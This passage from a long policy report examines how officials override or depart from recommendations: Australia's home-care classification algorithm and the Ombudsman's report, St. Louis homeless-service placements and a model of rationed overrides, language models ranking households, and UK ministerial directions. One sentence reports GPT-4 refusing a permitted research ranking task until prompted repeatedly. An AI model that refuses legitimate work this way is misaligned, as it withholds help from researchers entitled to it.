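| Request had no legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for in the published outcomes | 65 | 11% |

The department changed the original decision in 59 percent of the 224 cases known to have ended in a decision on the merits. If the 65 missing cases were included, the share would be 46 percent if the department had affirmed all of them and 68 percent if it had changed them all.

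This is not the algorithm's error rate, because people who request a review probably have stronger grounds than those who do not, and many of the complaints may concern an answer the assessor entered wrongly. The figures could also underestimate the problem, because most people who receive too little may never ask for a review, especially as they often do not know how the algorithm reached their level. The Hindustan Times article describes the process as cumbersome and stressful, which may also explain some of the withdrawals.

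The reviews are a poor substitute for a record of overrides because they rely on the older person to notice the problem, find out how to object and meet a deadline, often while ill. If assessors could override the algorithm, someone with clinical training would notice the problem and could explain it on the day. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people with such disputes, reported a 50 percent rise in requests for information and advocacy over three months.

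Because assessors are banned from overriding the algorithm, the department also learns less about which needs the questionnaire misses. It sees a case only if somebody complains. It promised to monitor the algorithm's results, but the results alone do not show which ones assessors thought were wrong. The Ombudsman also found that the department made too little use of complaints to detect faults, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*.

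### Editing the answers

Assessors still decide what to enter in the questionnaire, and the department tells them to use clinical judgement at this stage. An assessor who disagrees with a level therefore has a strong reason to look again at the answers.

An assessor may have a legitimate reason to revisit an assessment, such as having ticked the wrong box or learning from a daughter that her mother falls at night. At launch, a delegate had to request a correction within 42 days of the original decision. In 2026 the government introduced a function for reopening and editing assessments. HelloCare acknowledged in June that this changed how staff could correct errors, but considered it inadequate because the algorithm still determined the final outcome.

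The new function makes mistakes easier to fix, but it could also be used for input adjustment. Suppose a man receives level 3, and his assessor, who believes he needs level 4, reopens the file and changes "needs some help with washing" to "needs full help". This is input adjustment if the assessor made the change only to obtain level 4 rather than to correct a wrong answer, but the final questionnaire looks the same either way.

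There is no published evidence of how often assessors falsify answers to change the funding level. The ban on overrides gives them more reason to do so than Polish job counsellors had, since the counsellors who adjusted answers could have changed the profile openly instead. But Australian assessors may not know which answers would change the level, and a false entry could put their contract or professional standing at risk. If the software keeps both the original and edited answers, the department could compare them to see whether edits raise the level far more often than they lower it. Even a clear pattern would not prove falsification, because assessors are more likely to hear about mistakes that leave somebody with too little help.

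### Escalation to the department

In July 2026, Rae said that an assessment organisation will be able to refer a case to the System Governor, the head of the department, if it believes that the tool does not reflect the person's needs. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that in October the government announced a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. This appears to be the same route that Rae described.

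People who disagree with a result will then have several routes, each with a different record:

| Route | Who starts it | Who decides | What the file is likely to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Assessor, for short-term or residential care only | Assessor and delegate | The assessor's reason |
| Correction | Assessment staff | The algorithm, using the new answers | The edited answers |
| Reconsideration | Older person or registered supporter | Department | The person's objection and the department's decision |
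| Escalation, from January 2027 | Assessment organisation | System Governor | The organisation's clinical case and the reply |

Escalation would restore a formal record of assessors' clinical disagreement, which the ban removed for home-care levels. Like sign-off, it requires a higher official to agree before anything changes. Its value will depend on how many cases qualify as exceptional and how quickly the department answers, since a slow reply may be no better than a refusal for someone whose illness is progressing fast.

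The law may also limit the escalation route. The delegates who classify people exercise the System Governor's powers, so the Rules that bind them presumably bind the System Governor too. Unless the government amends the Rules, the department may be able to correct the answers in an escalated case but not to award a level the algorithm would not produce. The same limit may apply to reconsiderations. The Ombudsman doubted that the escalation procedure would be enough.

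### The Ombudsman's findings

The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight, transparency and review essential to protecting older people. Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter asking the government to restore human oversight.

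The report, published on 26 October 2026, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Its central finding was that assessors have no legal authority to replace the algorithm's decisions on eligibility, funding or priority, even when they consider a decision clinically inappropriate. Anderson concluded that a reasonable person would lack confidence in the system's fairness and consistency, which undercuts the government's main defence of the ban.

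One complaint came from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease. The system gave her an expected wait of 10 to 11 months, although she already needed a lot of help. SocialMag notes that a single complaint cannot show how well the system works in general.

The report also found that the department had given misleading information about its trials and consultations, suggesting that they concerned the current tool when they had concerned earlier versions and earlier legislation. The department had held no meaningful consultation on the current model.

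Anderson said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department disclosed more about it. The official who wrote the email of 19 October 2025 had said that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. These statements don't conflict, because regression equations are simple enough for an expert to check, but only once they have been published. The department released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, nearly a year after the launch. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce an assessment result.

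Two of the findings concern recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, the public inquiry into that scheme:

- People affected by automated decisions should have a clear way to seek review and an explanation in plain language, and the public should have access to the business rules and algorithms.
- A body should monitor and audit automated decisions.

The Ombudsman found that the department had complied with neither recommendation. The first failure is more telling, because the official discussed that recommendation in the October 2025 email and saw no technical obstacle to expert scrutiny. It is harder to hold one department responsible for the second, because a monitoring body for the whole government is a matter for ministers and parliament.

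The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong. Anderson said many results were inappropriate, according to Orange City Life, but the investigation produced no error rate to support that judgement. Its report is strong evidence about the law and the system's preparation and oversight, but much weaker evidence about the algorithm's accuracy.

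Of the Ombudsman's ten recommendations, the most important is to change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Others call for:

- an independent review of the system
- a comprehensive review of the legislation on needs assessments and the rules behind the algorithm
- clearer explanations of how to seek a review
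- stronger audits.

Of the two proposed grounds for substitution, "clinically inappropriate" would require the delegate to say what the algorithm missed and why it matters. "Best interests" is much looser, because more funding would be in almost any applicant's interests. A delegate who wrote only "best interests" would be giving a generic reason in Brandes's sense. Parliament could limit the problem by requiring the delegate to name the applicant's need and explain why the algorithm's funding level would not meet it.

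The department "noted" the recommendation without accepting it and pointed to its escalation process for complex cases. Rae and the health minister, Mark Butler, conceded that the assessments were not always right. They have announced an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms, and its report should reach parliament in the first half of 2027. If the reviewers compare the levels the algorithm assigns with people's needs and later health, they could provide the evidence about its accuracy that the Ombudsman did not seek in the investigation.

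### The override bill and the Senate inquiry

Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on health and aged care, has introduced a bill to restore the override and change what decision notices must contain. Better notices would help people decide whether to seek a review, even when no assessor objected. According to the Change.org petition, the Senate has passed the bill but the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

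Legislation would have to settle whether the older person can challenge a delegate's substituted decision, and whether delegates may lower a level as well as raise it. Allowing delegates to lower levels could correct overpayments and help control costs, but it would expose some people to cuts that the algorithm had not recommended.

In late November 2026, a Senate committee also supported changing the law. Its interim report on Support at Home made 19 recommendations, including that clinicians should be able to override the assessment algorithms (Cedar News, *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed*, 2026). The committee wants the override to happen during the assessment. That would be faster than escalating the case to the head of the department, and the assessor's reason would date from the time of the decision.

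Senators argued that the two algorithms often underestimate people's needs. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) said that the programme was too often accelerating people's decline and sending them into residential care or hospital sooner. But it attributed this to the assessment tool together with co-payments, higher prices and over-reliance on hardship schemes, so it does not show how much harm the missing override has caused. Co-payments alone could have a large effect, since people pay between 5 and 80 percent of the cost of services such as cleaning and gardening.

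The committee's Labor members reserved their comments for the final report, and the inquiry now runs until November 2027. The government maintains that its escalation route deals with exceptional cases. As of late November 2026, assessors still could not change an ongoing home-care level.

### Planned rules for automated decisions

The federal government is also planning a general framework for automated decisions, iTnews reported in July 2026 (*Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). It would matter most for home care if it specified when officials must be able to override an automated result.

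Disability support raises the same issue. The National Disability Insurance Scheme is moving towards computer-guided tools that generate a person's budget after a needs assessment, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. A bill on the scheme deals with automated "evaluative determinations", which suggests decisions that require judgement about a person's circumstances. The department could defend its ban on home-care overrides on the grounds that the Rules had already fixed the criteria for each level. That defence would be harder to make for a decision that the law describes as evaluative.

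## St. Louis homeless services: reconstructing and rationing departures

In Australian home care, an algorithm sets the funding level and assessors cannot change it. In St. Louis, Missouri, by contrast, homeless services caseworkers decided where each household would go between 2008 and 2014, and no algorithm advised them. Researchers later worked out the caseworkers' usual rule from their past decisions and counted the placements that differed from it. They also built a mathematical model of how an official should use a limited number of overrides.

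The placements counted as departures are more accurately called "inferred departures," because nobody had given the caseworkers a recommendation to depart from. The caseworkers recorded no reasons that could confirm or correct the inference.

### Need and benefit

Households phoned a hotline, and caseworkers chose a service for them. Emergency shelter provides a bed for the night, for at most one or two months. Transitional housing lasts up to 24 months and includes a case manager who helps with problems such as addiction, according to *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022). Transitional housing costs more than emergency shelter and is scarcer.

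The household in most need is not always the one that would benefit most. In an invented example, one place in transitional housing is free. A man who has slept on the street for years has an 80 percent chance of needing homeless services again within two years if he goes to a shelter, and a 75 percent chance if he gets the place. For a mother who has just lost her job, the chances are 50 and 20 percent. He is at greater risk, but the place would lower his risk by 5 percentage points and hers by 30.

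Caseworkers have to answer both to federal guidelines, which often put the most vulnerable first, and to funders, who judge their agencies by how many households leave homelessness (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, *Discretionary Trees*, 2023).

### Inferring the usual rule

For that study, the researchers fitted decision trees to records from 75 agencies in St. Louis. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. The researchers allowed at most four questions in a row, reasoning that busy staff handle routine cases with simple rules. The trees could use 34 facts about each household, such as age, income, disability and the number of calls to the hotline.

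The tree for transitional housing selected households headed by a man with a monthly income of $666.50 or less who had called the hotline before or was under 23. It also selected households headed by a woman under 19. Given one household that received transitional housing and one that did not, the tree would rank the recipient higher 87 percent of the time. The figure for the emergency shelter tree was 76 percent. A much more complex model reached about 94 percent for both services, so caseworkers' decisions were more consistent than the short rules showed.

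About 24 percent of placements (3,065 of 12,546) differed from the trees' predictions. They included 688 *upgrades*, in which the trees predicted shelter but the household got transitional housing, and 749 *downgrades*, in which the reverse happened. The rest involved rapid rehousing or homelessness prevention.

The researchers compared each group with 1,000 random groups of the same size, drawn from households with the same prediction. Both upgraded and downgraded households were less vulnerable than the random groups. Upgraded households also stood to gain more from transitional housing than the random groups did, while downgraded households stood to lose no more than average. The researchers concluded that caseworkers were using their experience to improve outcomes.

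### What the reconstruction can show without reasons

These results are good evidence that the inferred departures were not random, but weaker evidence of why caseworkers made them. The researchers estimated vulnerability and benefit afterwards, so the caseworkers saw neither estimate. A caseworker who judged that a young mother would do well in transitional housing would produce this pattern, but so might a programme that had vacancies and accepted only young mothers. A one-sentence record of the caseworker's reason could have distinguished these explanations.

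The number of inferred departures also depends on the tree depth the analyst chooses, so the same placement can count as a departure under one tree but not another. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler returned to the St. Louis records and kept only the households for which both the prediction and the placement were shelter or transitional housing. The departure rate was 21.3 percent with the original trees, 23.4 percent with trees two questions deep and 19.7 percent with trees six deep. Among households predicted to go to a shelter, the share upgraded fell from 16.2 percent with the shallowest trees to 9.4 percent with the deepest.

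The researchers acknowledge that some departures they counted may be errors in the tree, and that they may have missed some real ones. They cannot estimate how many, because nobody wrote down the routine at the time. The tree does seem stable, since refitting it ten times gave nearly identical predictions. They also note that the more complex model predicts placements far better, which suggests that deviations from the short rule follow a pattern. But that pattern may be a more detailed routine, in which case some of what they counted as discretion was ordinary practice.

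A reconstructed rule also describes what caseworkers usually did, whether or not it was right. The trees treated men and women differently, perhaps because men had more of the problems that transitional housing addresses, such as addiction, but possibly because of bias. If most caseworkers shared a bias, the tree would learn it as the rule and count a fair decision as a departure. An auditor who compares decisions with a written policy does not have this problem.

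### A limited supply of overrides

*Budgeting Discretion* also examines when an official should override a recommendation if each override leaves fewer for later. The limit may be a formal quota, or it may result from scarce housing or how many overrides a manager will tolerate.

In the model, an official makes T decisions and may override K times. Two households arrive for each decision, and only one can have a place. The default gives it to the needier household. The official sees how much the place would improve each household's welfare. If the less needy household would benefit more, the gain from overriding, G, is the difference between the two improvements. Otherwise, G is zero. Since the model draws both improvements independently from the same distribution, the default is the better choice with probability p = 1/2.

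Let W(t, k) be the extra welfare that an official can expect from k overrides with t decisions left. It is zero when either number is zero. In all other cases:

W(t, k) = p × W(t − 1, k) + (1 − p) × E[max{W(t − 1, k), G + W(t − 1, k − 1)}]

The first term covers decisions in which the default is best, so the official keeps all k overrides. The second covers the rest, where E is an average over the possible gains. The official either saves the override or takes the gain and continues with one fewer, whichever is worth more. The best policy is therefore a threshold rule, under which the official overrides if

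G ≥ W(t − 1, k) − W(t − 1, k − 1).

The right-hand side is the value of keeping that override for later decisions. It falls as fewer decisions remain and is lower for an official who has many overrides left.

The main theorem shows that, for given values of T, K and p, how often such an official overrides depends only on the shape of the distribution of improvements. If every improvement becomes ten times larger, so do the gains and the threshold, and the official overrides exactly as often. Adding the same amount to every improvement doesn't change the rate either, because the official compares two households and the addition cancels out. Waiting is worthwhile when a few cases offer enormous gains, but it adds little when most gains are similar, so the official then uses overrides more evenly or earlier.

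If officials behave this way, a departure rate doesn't measure how much good the departures do. Two agencies could have the same rate even though a departure at one does ten times as much good as a departure at the other.

### One override and two decisions

The smallest interesting case has T = 2 and K = 1. Suppose improvements follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so larger improvements are rarer. Half the time, the less needy household would gain no more than the other, so G is zero. The other half of the time, G follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.

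At the second decision the official has no reason to save the override and will use it for any gain. Its expected value then is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the official uses it at the first decision only if G exceeds 0.5. The chance of that is 0.5 × e^(−0.5), or about 0.303. The official still has the override at the second decision with probability 0.697 and uses it half the time, so the chance of using it then is 0.697 × 0.5, or about 0.35.

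| | First decision | Second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Official overrides | 30% | 35% |
| Official sees a gain but follows the default | 20%, to save the override | 15%, because none is left |
| Default is already best | 50% | 50% |

Following this rule adds 0.80 to total welfare on average. An official who took the first available gain would add 0.75, and one who could override both times would add 1. Waiting for a larger gain therefore recovers only 0.05 of the 0.25 lost to the limit.

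### Vacancies, Mondays and months

The researchers tested whether caseworkers in St. Louis behaved consistently with the model by relating each day's inferred departures to the calendar and to the number of people who had left each service in the previous seven days. They report odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and a ratio above 1 means the odds were higher. In the table, bold marks results whose 95 percent confidence interval excludes 1.

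| | All inferred departures | Upgrades | Downgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each extra exit from shelter | 0.995 | **0.971** | **1.026** |
| Each extra exit from transitional housing | 0.995 | 1.021 | **0.952** |
| Monday, compared with Tuesday to Friday | **1.244** | 1.140 | **1.241** |
| Weekend, compared with Tuesday to Friday | **0.762** | 0.813 | **0.639** |
| November, compared with October | **0.705** | 0.880 | 0.677 |
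| December, compared with October | **0.592** | 0.730 | **0.547** |
| January, compared with October | 0.789 | 1.125 | **0.612** |
| June, compared with October | **0.710** | 1.027 | **0.522** |

The odds ratios for exits look tiny because each is for a single exit. A typical difference of 4.4 exits from transitional housing is associated with 19 percent lower odds of a downgrade. If one in three households would otherwise be downgraded, the share would fall to about 29 percent.

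Caseworkers thus departed from their usual rule towards whichever service had recently gained space. In the model, an opening makes an override easier and so lowers the threshold for one. The researchers call this a consistency check, because the same result would follow if discretion simply responded to scarcity. Another, simpler explanation is that the tree does not account for vacancies. If transitional housing is full, a household that the tree would send there has to go to a shelter, and this counts as a downgrade even if the caseworker agreed with the tree. The researchers argue that availability alone does not explain the pattern, since they compared households with the same prediction. But that prediction ignores vacancies, so the comparison does not rule out this explanation.

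The results for downgrades also depend on the method. When the researchers replaced the rolling seven-day totals with totals for the previous calendar week, neither kind of exit was significantly related to downgrades. More exits from shelter were still associated with fewer upgrades.

The calendar results are harder to interpret. October is the start of the federal fiscal year, so a high rate in October and on Mondays could mean that caseworkers used their discretion early in the year and the week. The researchers warn that staffing and intake could produce the same pattern. Households that wait through a weekend may arrive on Monday in worse condition, and the usual rule may suit fewer of them. The odds of a downgrade on a Sunday were only about 3 percent of those on a Monday, which looks more like the effect of an office schedule than of caseworkers having used up their discretion. The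 rate also did not fall steadily over the year, and from February to May it was not clearly different from October's.

The model gives little reason to expect a strong early peak. In the two-decision case, only one of the distributions the researchers tried made early use more likely, and only slightly; in that distribution, the improvements were almost identical. The researchers also tested whether departures became more sensitive to the remaining supply of transitional places as the fiscal year went on, and found no evidence of this. They therefore present the calendar patterns as a description, not as evidence of rationing.

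### What a cap would do to the recorded reasons

St. Louis never gave caseworkers a fixed number of overrides, but some child-protection staff in Allegheny County believed they had an unspoken monthly limit. If an agency set a real cap and asked for reasons only when officials used an override, the record would leave out much of their disagreement. In the two-decision example, the official disagrees with the default once on average but overrides only 0.65 times, so about a third of the disagreements would have no recorded reason.

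Officials who are saving overrides would skip cases where the gain is smaller, so the missing third would not be a random sample, and the recorded reasons would describe the most serious cases. This would make faults in the algorithm harder to find. A questionnaire that slightly underestimates the needs of every applicant with a night-time problem could do a lot of harm in total without any single case being worth an override. The agency would see no recorded reasons that mentioned nights and might conclude that the questionnaire worked.

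The official's standard for overriding would also appear to fall. In the example, the average gain from an override is 1.5 at the first decision and 1 at the second, where any gain is enough to justify one. A supervisor reading the reasons in order would see strong cases followed by weaker ones and might suspect carelessness, although the official had followed the best possible rule. To interpret the file, the supervisor would need to know how many overrides the official had left at the time of each decision.

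The number of overrides left in the quarter would often be part of the true reason for a decision. An official might refuse an override for one family, then grant one to a similar family a month later because it was the last week of the quarter and two overrides remained. Few officials would write this down, since it has nothing to do with either family's needs. The second family's record would look complete, and the first family would have no record of the disagreement to use in an appeal.

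Requiring officials to give reasons for following a recommendation, as well as for departing from one, would reveal these cases. But an honest entry would say that the official thought the recommendation was wrong and followed it to keep an override for later. In the United Kingdom, such an entry might help an applicant argue that the official had fettered their discretion. Officials would be tempted to write something blander, or to avoid the cap by adjusting the inputs. A cap does help readers of the record in one way, because an official's choice to use an override early is a sign of strong conviction.

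### Scores and case conferences

Soon after the period the researchers studied, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) required communities to assess homeless households in a more standard way. Its *Coordinated Entry Notice* set requirements for "coordinated entry", a common process for assessing households and referring them to housing. According to *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025), such a system needs clear points of entry, such as a central call centre, and a standard assessment. Communities often keep the results in a shared database.

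The best-known assessment is the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), a fixed scoring rule. A household answers questions about its housing history, health and social support, and the points for each answer are added up to give a score. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 1,000 North American communities have used it. Critics say it is biased against some groups and oversimplifies complex needs, and it has since lost favour.

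All Chicago, a non-profit, reports that the city's system assesses ten times as many households as it houses, so a place on the list is far from a guarantee of housing. In October 2024, Chicago adopted a new prioritisation plan, which determines the order of the list and therefore who gets matched to housing. HUD requires such plans to be based on vulnerability and need, and their criteria to be public.

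Many communities combine the list with case conferences, where staff from several agencies discuss particular households. *Youth/Young Adult Case Conferencing Agenda & Expectations* schedules two hours every Thursday. Staff review the past week's referrals and current vacancies, then discuss problems facing households in the top 40 on the list. They focus on those that a housing provider has turned down or that missed an appointment, and on the most vulnerable people for whom ordinary referrals are not working.

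Local rules formally include these discussions. KCRHA's *CE Policies and Procedures* (2024), which cover the Seattle area, provide for both nominations and case conferences. Under the Maricopa Association of Governments' *CE Policies and Procedures* (2025), for the Phoenix area, matching, referrals and case conferences are separate steps. Austin ECHO's *Coordinated Entry Written Standards* (2022) provide for staff discussions of a by-name list and let clients request a review of their assessment.

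A conference can change who gets a vacancy by passing over the household at the top of the list, perhaps because the flat has stairs and the applicant uses a wheelchair, or by bringing forward a household whose score leaves out something important. Rules on refusals help to document the first kind of change. OneHome's *Updated Guidance for Assigning People to the Community Queue*, from the Denver area's coordinated entry system, tells housing providers to explain in detail why they denied a household. OneHome's staff, rather than the provider, then read the reasons and decide whether the household returns to a queue, and which one.

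To explain why a conference brought another household forward, the minutes would need to record the original order, the household that moved, the fact that justified the move and, as in US organ allocation, everyone who was passed over. A denial reason does not provide that explanation. If the local rules treat the score as just one of several considerations, it may not even be clear that a departure took place.

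Recent data from St. Louis show that scores and placements can be only loosely connected. *Street-Level AI* used assessments from 2021 to 2024, when the community had both the VI-SPDAT and a second score for medical frailty, to test how well each score predicted who received intensive housing. The measure is the probability that a score gave higher priority to a household that received intensive housing than to one that did not, so 50 percent is no better than chance. The result for the VI-SPDAT was about 69 percent for single adults, 53 percent for families and 51 percent for young people. The frailty score did little better for families and young people.

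Placements also depend on which homes are vacant and who is eligible for them, so these figures do not show that caseworkers overrode the scores in half of all cases. Without recorded reasons, researchers in 2025 were no better able to separate the effect of discretion from that of vacancies than those who studied the years before scores existed.

### Language models as advisers

*Street-Level AI* mainly tested whether large language models could advise on these decisions. In one task, eight models chose which of two households should get transitional housing and which a shelter bed, using ten published pairs that lay volunteers had judged in an earlier experiment. Like the volunteers, the models did not consistently favour either need or benefit when given only the households' details, but each model consistently favoured one or the other when given only predictions of who would return to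 homelessness. GPT-4 at first refused the task on the grounds that it was unqualified, but answered after repeated prompting.

In the other task, two small models ranked real households from their questionnaire answers. The researchers asked each model to compare two households at a time, covering about 40 percent of all possible pairs, and combined the results into a ranking. They then repeated the process. A correlation of 1 between a model's two runs would mean the order was the same, and 0 would mean the orders were unrelated.

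| | Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | DeepSeek (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The rankings also barely correlated with the official VI-SPDAT scores, with coefficients ranging from −0.20 to 0.22. The instructions may account for part of this mismatch, because they told the models to choose whom to "prioritize" without saying that the most vulnerable should come first. But they cannot explain why the same model produced inconsistent rankings.

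The two models were small even for 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the best models now available. The researchers chose models they could run on their own machines to keep confidential records off outside servers. An agency with similar privacy rules might also be limited to models it can run itself.

In a follow-up, *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) separate two kinds of consistency. The first is whether a model's preferences within one run fit a single ranking. They may not, because the model may prefer household A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers measure this with a coefficient that is 1 when there are no such circles and 0 when there are as many as possible. Five households form ten groups of three, of which at most five can be circular, so a single circle gives a coefficient of 0.8. The second is whether two runs produce the same list.

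A model can do well on one measure of consistency and badly on the other. For example, a model that put the households in random order and based every comparison on that order would be consistent within each run, but its ranking would change from run to run. On real data from homeless services and emergency departments, a Llama model was the most consistent within runs and a Qwen model was the most consistent between runs. Pokharel and colleagues recommend checking both measures, and note that neither can detect a bias that is perfectly consistent.

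Inconsistent rankings between runs would make any count of departures unreliable. If a language model ranks a family third on one run and fortieth on the next, a caseworker who houses that family may have followed the recommendation or departed from it, depending on which run is in the file. A caseworker could also repeat the request until the model produced the desired ranking, which would have the same result as adjusting the inputs, even though every answer in the questionnaire would be true. To prevent this, the agency would have to save every run, with the model version and exact instructions, and decide in advance which run counts.

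## British ministers and councils: departing from official advice

In St. Louis, researchers had to reconstruct the usual rule before they could count departures from it. British government has two older procedures, both for advice from people rather than algorithms, that put the advice and the decision to reject it in writing. If a minister wants to spend money in a way that fails set tests, the department's most senior official asks the minister for a written order. If councillors reject a planning officer's recommendation, they may have to explain why, and a court can cancel the decision if they do not.

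### How a ministerial direction works

Each organisation in central government has an *accounting officer*, usually its senior official, who answers to Parliament for its spending. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the rulebook for public spending, sets four standards that accounting officers must apply:

| Standard | What the accounting officer asks |
|---|---|
| Regularity | Does the spending have a legal basis, Parliament's authority and Treasury approval, and does it fit the budget? |
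| Propriety | Does it meet high standards of public conduct and Parliament's expectations? |
| Value for money | Is it good value for the public purse as a whole, compared with the alternatives or with doing nothing? |
| Feasibility | Can the department deliver it accurately, sustainably and on time with the resources it has? |

A proposal that fails a standard then goes through these steps:

1. The accounting officer tells the minister about the conflict and considers whether a change to the proposal would resolve it.
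2. If no change would, and the minister still wants to proceed, the accounting officer asks for a *ministerial direction*, a formal written instruction. The request must name the standard that the proposal fails.
3. The minister gives the direction. If it is oral, someone must promptly confirm it in writing.
4. The accounting officer carries it out "without further ado" and sends the papers to the Treasury, two committees of MPs and the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office.
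5. The accounting officer publishes the request and the direction, unless the public interest requires confidentiality. In that case, the same readers still get the papers, with an estimate of when the need for secrecy will end.

The duty to explain falls mainly on the adviser. The Treasury tells accounting officers to specify their objection, but it does not tell ministers to answer it. Ministers usually give some reasons anyway, because they know the letter will be published.

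A direction makes the minister responsible for the choice, but it does not make irregular spending regular or protect an unlawful decision from the courts. Australian home-care assessors faced a similar limit, since even a good clinical reason could not give them a legal power they lacked.

### The grant to Kids Company

Kids Company, a charity for vulnerable young people that worked mainly in south London, received at least £42 million from central government between 1996 and 2015, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2015). Civil Service World's *Kids Company collapse* reports that officials had raised concerns about the charity's finances at least six times since 2002. With each new round of funding, the government planned to make the charity less dependent on grants.

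In April 2015 the Cabinet Office gave Kids Company £4.265 million on condition that the charity overhauled its finances. Two months later, the charity asked for another £3 million to pay for a restructuring. Richard Heaton, the department's permanent secretary and accounting officer, wrote to his ministers on 26 June to request a direction. He did not think the charity had met the conditions of the April grant, and he had "limited confidence" that it would carry out its new plans. He also said he would report the grant to the National Audit Office, according to Civil Society's *Cabinet Office ministers overruled their top civil servant to give Kids Company* (2015). Reporting a direction to the auditors is standard procedure.

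The ministers, Oliver Letwin and Matthew Hancock, replied the following Monday. In their direction, Letwin and Hancock (2015) acknowledged Heaton's doubts about the charity's ability to restructure and about value for money. They overruled him because of the charity's "inspirational work" with young people and because it had promised changes to its leadership, management and governance, which in their judgement gave it a realistic prospect of surviving. The direction would take effect only when the charity had agreed to the conditions they attached to the money, according to the Cabinet Office's *Kids Company funding*.

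The first reason is close to generic in Brandes's sense, because it would have supported any grant the charity had received. The second is specific and addresses Heaton's objection. But Heaton doubted the charity's promises because of its record, and the ministers did not explain why, or on what evidence, they believed the new ones.

The department published the letters in July, and in August the charity became insolvent and closed. The National Audit Office announced an investigation in September (Foster, 2015, *National Audit Office to investigate Kids Company funding*). MPs later concluded that ministers should not have overruled the advice, Civil Service World reported. The collapse does not prove the decision was unreasonable when ministers made it, and Heaton himself told MPs that the ministers had "quite reasonably" seen the grant as a gamble, according to BuzzFeed. Because both sides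 had written down their views beforehand, MPs could judge the decision by what ministers knew at the time and ask them to defend the reasons they had given.

The larger April grant, of £4.265 million, left no such record because the procedure starts with an adviser's objection, and Heaton did not object. He told MPs that he had approved the grant without seeking a direction, in the hope that it would finally put the charity on a secure footing, although he was "not totally comfortable" with it. His doubts became public only when MPs questioned him, after the charity had failed. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, found that the funding had been "never seriously questioned, let alone stopped", according to Civil Service World's *Kids Company*.

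### How many directions ministers give

Ministers gave seven directions in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020, according to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021). Most of the 2020 directions concerned pandemic support for businesses. The number then fell, with two between October 2020 and mid-November 2021, according to a Treasury minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Agnew, *Ministerial Powers*, 2021). The government's collection, *Ministerial Directions*, has no published directions from 2011 to 2014, when Kids Company was receiving grants.

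These are minimum figures because some directions stay confidential. When an MP asked whether ministers had given any confidential directions since July 2024, Murray replied only that the Treasury does not publish that information (*Ministerial Powers*, 2026).

The counts can't be turned into a departure rate either, because nobody publishes how many proposals accounting officers assessed. A low count could mean that ministers usually accept advice, that officials find acceptable compromises, or that officials avoid making formal objections. In 2016 the National Audit Office found signs that officials were avoiding objections. Accounting officers seemed to lack the confidence to challenge ministers, partly because they thought it would damage their careers. The Polish job counsellors who avoided formal disagreement were reluctant to reject a recommendation, whereas in Whitehall the officials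 who give the advice may be reluctant to object.

A minister may issue a direction even when the adviser does not disagree. In 2025 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, directed his department to keep British Steel's blast furnaces running. The permanent secretary, Gareth Davies, supported acting quickly but lacked the evidence to say that the plan met the standards. Markson, in *British Steel*, quotes him as saying that he was not calling the intervention unfeasible or poor value, so counting this case as a rejection of advice would be misleading. Davies's letter recorded that he did not know whether the plan met the standards. A scoring program can do the same only if its designers have given it a way to withhold a score.

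Another direction from 2025 is closer to overriding an algorithm, because the adviser was applying fixed limits. UK Export Finance, which guarantees loans for exporters, normally keeps within set risk limits. Ministers told it to guarantee a loan to the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover after a cyber-attack, although the loan fell outside those limits. The government published the letters on 27 October, in *Government supports Jaguar Land Rover through provision of a guarantee* (2025). Seventeen days later, the chair of the Public Accounts Committee wrote to the agency's chief executive about the direction, in *Letter from the Chair to the Chief Executive of UK Export Finance* (2025).

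The attention that ministerial directions receive depends on their being rare. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that Parliament and the press might give each of the 19 directions in 2020 less scrutiny because there were so many.

### When councillors reject a planning officer's advice

In England, council officers decide most planning applications, and a committee of councillors decides the larger or more disputed ones. For these, a planning officer writes a report that describes the site, sets out the relevant policies, summarises the objections and ends with a recommendation. The council publishes the report before the committee meets. Councillors may depart from the recommendation because the decision is legally theirs.

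Whether a council must give reasons for a planning decision depends on the decision. Legislation requires reasons for refusing planning permission or attaching conditions to it, because the applicant may want to appeal. Councils have no general duty to explain why they granted permission, but they must give reasons when a project needs an environmental impact assessment. In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that common law, which judges develop through their decisions, can also require reasons when fairness demands them. This would typically apply when councillors grant permission against their officers' advice and despite strong public opposition, for a project that departs substantially from the development plan or other important policies.

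The case concerned a plan for 521 homes and a retirement village in a protected landscape outside Dover, with a hotel and conference centre on another site. The council's officers thought the plan would seriously harm the landscape. They recommended approval only if the developer cut the number of homes to 365 and kept the most sensitive part of the site clear. Consultants had advised that the smaller scheme would still be financially viable. In 2013 the committee approved all 521 homes.

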